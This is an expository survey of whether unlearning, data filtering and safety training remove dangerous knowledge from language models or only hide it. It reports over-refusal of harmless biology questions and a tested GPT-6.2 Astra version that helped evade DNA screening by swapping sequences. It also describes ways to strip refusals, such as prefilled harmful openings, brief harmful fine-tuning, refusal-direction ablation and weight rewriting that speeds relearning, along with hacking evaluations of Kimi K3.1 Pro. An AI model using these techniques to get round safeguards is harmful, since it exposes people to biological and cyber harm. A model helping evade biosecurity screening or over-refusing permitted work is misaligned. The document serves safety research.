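Work on very small networks suggests why unrelated training can restore a suppressed fact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), the researchers could see how the network's weights encoded each concept. When they erased one concept and then trained the network on others, the weights moved almost directly back along the path of the erasure.

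### A thin layer over pretrained abilities

Unlike unlearning, ordinary fine-tuning is not meant to remove knowledge. An influential early study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), looked inside models to see how much fine-tuning changes them. The researchers trained small networks on artificial tasks so that they knew what abilities each network had.

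In one experiment, researchers pretrained a network to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always had one more "b" than "a". The network could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one, and the evidence suggests that it did roughly that. When the researchers disabled 5 to 15 neurons, the network went back to counting "a". They call such a thin addition to an existing ability a "wrapper". Fine-tuning with larger steps sometimes changed the network more deeply.

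The researchers also tested language models trained on simple children's stories. They trained some models to write stories with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. They trained a control model only on stories without twists. They then trained all the models to write twists and measured how often each did so. The table shows one of the two comparisons in which both models started at the same level.

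| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then learned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model that had once been able to write twists recovered faster than the control, which eventually caught up. Almost all the study's percentages for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only a small number of stories. But the general pattern held in all six versions of the fine-tuning, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

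Suppressed knowledge may not survive very long fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of its rules. Early in fine-tuning, the networks could relearn most of the suppressed rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after very long fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore do more than add a wrapper, at least in small networks. Safety training is usually brief compared with pretraining, so it is more likely to resemble the early stage, but that may change as post-training grows.

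### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training often changes mainly the start of a chat model's reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from, measuring how differently each pair predicted the words of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

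Even a pretrained model with no safety training rarely gives a harmful reply if the reply begins with a refusal. Starting replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% in the pretrained Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in the pretrained Gemma 7B. Pretraining had already taught these models how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could greatly reduce harmful replies by changing little more than the opening.

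When a reply began with the first words of a harmful answer instead of a refusal, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50%. Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to reward training scoring only the model's own answers. A model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely generates the middle of a harmful answer, so the training has few chances to penalise that text. The formula for the ideal trained model predicts much the same weakness.

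Retraining also quickly removed the refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful replies to 330 test requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. That is far too little training to teach a model the content of such varied answers, so most of it must have come from pretraining. However, the judge scored the replies for harmfulness, not accuracy. The researchers think the shallowness of safety training is also a likely reason why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

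Developers can extend safety training beyond the first words of a reply. Qi and colleagues did this with examples that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals, which protected better against several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard preference training still had a weak effect beyond the opening, and that presenting the training examples in stages strengthened it. Across three models, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe words 20 to 100 tokens into a reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0. These methods make harmful answers harder to draw out, but neither aims to remove the knowledge behind them.

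A model that fails to refuse a harmful request still seems able to recognise, partway through its answer, that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models have an internal signal that an answer is harmful, and that this signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer. Researchers can read the signal most easily by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

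### Switching off refusal from the inside

If refusal is a separate habit, it should be possible to disable it without changing anything else. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed this in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction, or pattern of internal activity, that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

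Removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. The attack was less successful on Llama 2 models when the prompt included their standard safety instructions, but anyone who has the weights can leave these out. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the attack produced 22.6% of the harmful behaviours tested with the instructions and 79.9% without them.

Later work has found several refusal directions rather than one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing details. Each category had its own direction, and some were almost unrelated to each other. Strengthening any of them made the model refuse more of everything, with differences mainly in how it phrased its refusals. When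 the researchers removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of impossible or incomplete requests.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two other corrections from 2025. One group found families of directions that can control refusal. Another found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

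The corrections change the account of how refusal works, but they support the conclusion that a small intervention can disable safety refusals, after which the model answers from what it already knew. Sometimes models refuse less even without such an intervention. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse WMDP questions less often when they have to answer with a letter. This supports using WMDP to test the knowledge of models that refuse, but it also means WMDP is a poor test of how safely a model behaves.

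### Toxicity that preference training bypassed

Researchers can, unsurprisingly, remove the refusals that safety training adds. Models learn toxic language earlier, during pretraining, and preference training might in principle erase it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this erasure in a medium-sized version of GPT-2 in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms" describes how researchers found sets of weights in a language model that made toxic words more likely when a prompt activated them. They then trained the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the model's weights hardly changed, including those that promoted toxic words. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network had together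 shifted its internal activity, so the prompts activated the toxic weights less strongly.

To check this explanation, Lee, Bai and colleagues made seven of these sets of weights easier to activate. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. They suspect that the penalty for drifting from the reference model encourages training to make small, scattered changes.

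Their account of the mechanism was incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested several models and found that the lower activity of toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the effect came from changes in other parts of the network. It is still unclear how DPO usually works, but the original result still holds, since a small change brought the toxicity back without any new toxic text. That experiment used GPT-2, which is very old, and a modern model with much longer reward training might change more.

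### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one's outputs

If the knowledge remains in the old weights, a developer could try moving the model's behaviour into new ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models.

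Their first experiment showed that a model can retain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone, to represent perfect filtering. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two were almost identical, so the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

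A developer who wants to remove knowledge doesn't have a perfectly filtered model to copy, so the researchers next used unlearned models as teachers. Students trained on their outputs were much slower to relearn the suppressed material than the teachers were, and in some cases almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher, and in an arithmetic task, students did worse when unlearning had left traces of the forbidden skill in the teacher and damaged the skills it was supposed to keep.

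Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairing them by distillation. More noise made the unlearning harder to undo, but the repair took longer. At its strongest, the method was as hard to undo as filtering the data and retraining from scratch. It used 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining did and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

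The results on WMDP were weaker. The method made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to retraining, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues think the cause was too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Another possible reason is that dangerous biology overlaps with the biology a model should keep, which makes the two harder to separate than English and Korean.

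### Why slow relearning does not prove removal

Like many filtering results, these distillation results rest on how slowly a model relearns. Rosati and colleagues argue that slow relearning cannot prove that information is missing, because two models can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds.

Two models that contain no information about a suppressed skill can still differ in how quickly they relearn it. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its output is a × b × x, and the suppressed skill is to output x. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, so the model shows no trace of the skill. One training step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the model then has the skill perfectly. If a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0, but a small change to either weight alone doesn't affect it, so the gradient is zero and the model never learns.

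Real networks also have many different sets of weights that compute the same function. Someone who holds the weights can easily switch from one set to another without any data or training. When the researchers did this to a small language model that had been through unlearning, its outputs stayed exactly the same, but the retraining needed to recover the suppressed knowledge fell from 280 steps to 25.

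They then applied the idea to two of O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* models, one unfiltered and one strongly filtered. They rewrote the filtered model's weights to make it learn faster and the unfiltered model's weights to make it learn more slowly. They trained all the models on 1,173 WMDP biology questions with answers, for 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on 100 held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
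|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower weights | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, faster weights | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The filtered model learned more slowly with its original weights, as O'Brien and colleagues had found in their much longer runs. When its weights were changed to speed up learning, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. The unfiltered model, with its weights changed to slow learning, took longer than either version of the filtered model, even though nothing had been removed from its training data. The experiment therefore shows that slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is missing.

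Rosati and colleagues also suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for such rewriting. Their evidence for this is much weaker. They compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one they had not sped up, and an attacker could presumably speed up both. The sped-up filtered model was still six points behind on the held-out questions, although with only 100 questions that gap could be chance. The questions also included the easily guessed ones, so the filtered model may have improved partly by getting better at taking the test rather than by learning biology.

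The test also used only 293 updates on exam questions, so it can't show how the models would compare after the far longer retraining that O'Brien and colleagues used. The researchers accept that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. Their formal claim is that guaranteeing tamper resistance requires some limit on how fast an attacker can make the model learn, as well as evidence that information is missing.

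Rewriting the weights in this way does not change any output, so the filtered models' low scores before retraining still stand. These models also never trained on the documents the filter removed, which remains the basic reason for thinking they lack the knowledge. It is less certain how much retraining an attacker would need to recover the knowledge. The published figures for filtered text models, token filtering and protein models all come from retraining the original weights, and a rewrite that takes little compute might lower them.

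Deeb and Roger's test is more reliable because a positive result doesn't depend on how fast the model learns. If independent facts return after training that did not include them, the model already had them, however long the training took. If they don't return, the model may have lacked them or may just have learned slowly. Nobody has yet run this test on a filtered model with facts screened for independence. Rosati's held-out questions come closest, but they were not screened for it.

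### The four tests compared

The table compares the results for filtering, unlearning and reward training. The column for reward training includes safety training with example answers, since most of the chat models in these studies had both. The filtering results are mainly for biology text, and the open-book result for unlearning comes from applying circuit breaking to models already trained on filtered data.

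| Test | Filtering | Unlearning | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, no source material | Near chance on fill-in questions, somewhat above chance on multiple choice | Often near chance | Refuses in conversation, but can still show its knowledge on multiple choice |
| Changes to the prompt or internal activity | Raise multiple-choice scores, with little sign of recovered facts | Can restore the full score | A changed opening or a disabled refusal direction brings out harmful answers |
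| Retraining | Harmless text restores nothing; relevant text restores much of the ability, at a speed that depends partly on how the weights are arranged | Usually restores the knowledge, including facts left out of the retraining; newer methods resist better | A few updates can remove most refusals |
| Open-book questions | Nearly as good as an unfiltered model | Mostly fails until retraining removes the block | Little tested; refusal is the only expected barrier |

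## What released models show

Most of the filtering experiments used models small enough to train twice, with and without the removed text. Reports on released models cover the much larger systems that people use. But developers rarely publish what they removed from the training data, and an unfiltered counterpart of a very large model would cost too much to train just for comparison. ESM3-open, the filtered protein model, is one of the few released models with such a counterpart. Refusals are easier to study because a developer can switch off the safeguards and have the same model tested again.

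### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has given the fullest account of filtering in a large released model. It introduced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, its open-weight model from July, that used far more computing for post-training and reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

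*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Removing tasks is also a form of filtering, since the model never attempts them and earns no reward for getting better at them.

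Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeds if it makes the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It has three attempts at each task. The table combines Maier's figures with figures for two other models from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

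| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Allowing three attempts makes strong models look more alike. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, compared with about 13% for K3. The filter would then have removed a fifth of the model's ability, which is still a modest effect.

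AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want to publish the weights of a model more capable of cyberattacks than any existing one. By Moonshot's own figures, the model ranked above DeepSeek's open model before the removals and below it afterward. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier replies that 81% on real exploit tasks is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

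The test is internal and only Moonshot has the version trained without the removals, so outsiders can't check the figures or repeat the comparison. The published scores also cover both versions only as Moonshot trained them, so they don't show how much retraining it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points. For an open-weight model, the amount of retraining needed matters more than the drop itself. Material on software flaws is presumably easier to collect than papers on dangerous pathogens, since security researchers publish so much of it.

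### Outside tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Outside testers can still measure how capable the released model is. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, obtained before the weights came out. On CyberGym-E2E, a software-security test, K3 scored 58% and K3.1 Pro scored 95%. On an index that combines security tests, K3 scored 41% and K3.1 Pro scored 64%, ahead of a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at 57%. The DeepSeek model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, so whether K3.1 Pro is the strongest open model at hacking depends on which skills a test includes.

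The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Kimi K3.1 Pro attack three simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran Kimi as released.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi completed a 23-step attack on the first network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. Both models failed all 12 attempts on the third network, which had no known weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every completed run,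 which supports Moonshot's claim that its model is behind the best closed ones.

The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what the model could do against a company that was monitoring its network. AISI also didn't test whether the model could develop new exploits, the skill that Moonshot's figures cover.

Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak or any retraining. The model's only built-in protection against attacks of this kind was therefore whatever loss of ability the data filter had caused.

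### Why filtering may do less for a skill

The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced fill-in scores to chance, whereas Moonshot's filter left most of the hacking ability in place. One likely reason is that the biology test depends more on knowing particular facts, and a model that never saw a fact about a virus can at best infer it or guess. An exploit task supplies the code and a hint, and the flaws were recent, so a model would have had little chance to memorise them. The model has to work out how the program behaves, try something, read the error and try again. Moonshot kept training its model on these general programming skills.

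Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. Eight are ordinary programming and two need security knowledge. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 35% of the time. If further training raises its success on each programming step to 98%, it completes the attack 69% of the time. If a filter then lowers its success on each security step to 80%, it still completes the attack 54% of the time, well above the original 35%. These numbers are invented, but Kimi's results have the same pattern. Franzen reports that K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general command-line work.

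The filtering's late start may also explain the small effect. Moonshot removed material from mid-training and reinforcement learning, but K3.1 Pro started from an already pretrained model, so the removals couldn't take out anything K3 had already learned. Rathi and Radford's filter also worked much less well when it started partway through pretraining. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to pretrain a strong programming model without security material from the beginning.

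The history of K3 suggests that missing data can matter for hacking too. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers gave K3 an overall score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. According to the US standards agency NIST, the testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. K3 was strong on general tests, but it never managed to run code of its own choosing on a set of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models did so on an average of 20.

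The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that the cause may lie in K3's training data. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of how to carry them out. If the accusation is true, K3's training data was filtered by accident, and its programming skill did not make up for the missing examples. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and K3's low score on Terminal-Bench suggests a simpler explanation, that K3 was poor at long computer tasks in general.

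*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the opposite approach to Moonshot's. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, added security data to its model's training and rewarded the model for finding flaws. The model got better at finding them as training increased, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. Security data therefore seems to add something beyond general programming ability, and developers can at least leave it out. But Moonshot's comparison suggests that a strong programming model can still become a capable attacker without security data in the later stages of training.

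### What OpenAI and other developers disclose

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, in August 2025. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes its model card, the document that describes a model at release. According to the card, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. The quoted statement does not specify how much text the filters removed or what effect they had.

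In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI also studied what someone with the weights could turn gpt-oss into, by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open models of the time.

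Such a study measures the danger of a release more directly than a test of the model as published, because it includes the retraining an attacker would do. But it can't show how much the filter contributed, since that would require retraining an unfiltered gpt-oss in the same way. The comparison with o3 also applies only to the models of 2025. It shows whether one more release adds to the danger, and a release can pass that test because other models are already capable.

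Public statements about newer models are vaguer. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment partly to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. That could mean removing text, adding good examples as Tice and colleagues did, or changing the proportions. Anthropic published its filtering experiment in detail, but the experiment used models trained specifically for it and doesn't show what the company removes from Claude's training data. Google DeepMind's posts on the traits that Gemini models inherit concern the example answers used in post-training, which is a different stage.

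Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that the large companies could do this research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributes the secrecy to competition and copyright worries. A company that described its filter precisely would also have to describe the data it started with. Moonshot's with-and-without figures are therefore unusual, even though they come from a launch announcement and an internal test.

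### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards

Developers have been more willing to let outsiders test refusals. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the versions shared an underlying model and differed only in their safeguards.

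The released product has two layers of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are the model's trained tendency to refuse. System-level safeguards are separate classifiers that block a conversation about dangerous biology, regardless of how the model would have answered. SecureBio also tested versions with the classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" version that had neither layer and was never released.

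In one test, the model worked as an agent and was asked to get around the screening that companies use to avoid making dangerous DNA. The table shows how often each version refused.

| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards, three configurations | 100% |

The railfree version scored 69.8% on this test, while the product with full safeguards refused every request. This is the most direct evidence from a current model that refusals can hide an ability without removing it.

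The results for the first version with its classifiers off were surprising, because earlier OpenAI models tested this way had refused every request. In some cases, this version swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio points out that the same help could work for a dangerous sequence. A reward for safe completions could plausibly encourage this behaviour, since the model avoids the most obviously harmful content and still gives a useful answer, but SecureBio's results don't establish the cause.

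SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions of the model on November 6. With the classifiers off, one of these versions refused every request on this test. A developer can therefore change a model's refusals on a particular task from almost never to always within about a week. The released product would have blocked these requests anyway, but SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important because users may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and because OpenAI may switch the classifiers off for trusted customers.

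SecureBio also measured the model's knowledge of virology with the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. The first version of the model scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts, and scored about the same on a newer edition of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts. All four versions in SecureBio's comparison scored between about 59% and 62%, so changing the safeguards hardly affected the measured knowledge.

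These scores exclude the questions that a model refused. If a model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly, its score is 60% instead of 36%. This is the right correction for measuring knowledge, but it can mislead if the refused questions are harder or easier than the rest. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests, yet had the highest scores once it excluded the refusals. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have ranked both models among the least knowledgeable.

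If OpenAI still filters biology out of its pretraining data, as it did for GPT-4o and gpt-oss, GPT-6.2 Astra's score shows that the filter leaves the model with far more practical virology knowledge than the experts in the comparison. The filter may remove only a narrow set of documents, or the model may be capable enough to infer much of what is missing. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same model trained without the filter might have scored even higher.

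### Refusals that change after release

A company can keep adjusting a closed model's safeguards after release, so the figures in a model card may soon be out of date. SecureBio tracks these changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that biologists with doctorates wrote and sorted into three groups. The first covers the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The second covers risky research that should be open to verified scientists. The third covers harmless biology, including questions that are close to being risky.

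BioTIER measures the share of prompts from the first two groups that a model refuses and the share from the third that it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports changes in three models. The Gemini figures come from repeated tests for the original BioTIER paper, and the other figures come from tests in October and early November 2026.

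| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 74% | Steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Steady, near 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight rise, 97% to 99% |

Most other models were steady. Opus 5.5 changed within a single week, between October 29 and November 5. Before the change, it over-refused severely, failing to answer almost two thirds of the harmless and near-boundary questions. Afterwards it answered far more of them and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones, so Anthropic seems to have made its classifiers more accurate instead of just more lenient. Anthropic has said it continues to reduce their false alarms. Grok 4.7 seems to have just become more lenient, since it refused noticeably fewer hazardous prompts and had almost no over-refusal to fix.

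In all three cases, SecureBio attributes the change mainly to the system-level blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals, for example, at first came entirely from the model itself and later came almost entirely from a separate classifier. A published refusal rate for a closed model therefore measures the whole product on a particular date, and may reveal little about how training changed the model. It also doesn't carry over to open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers.
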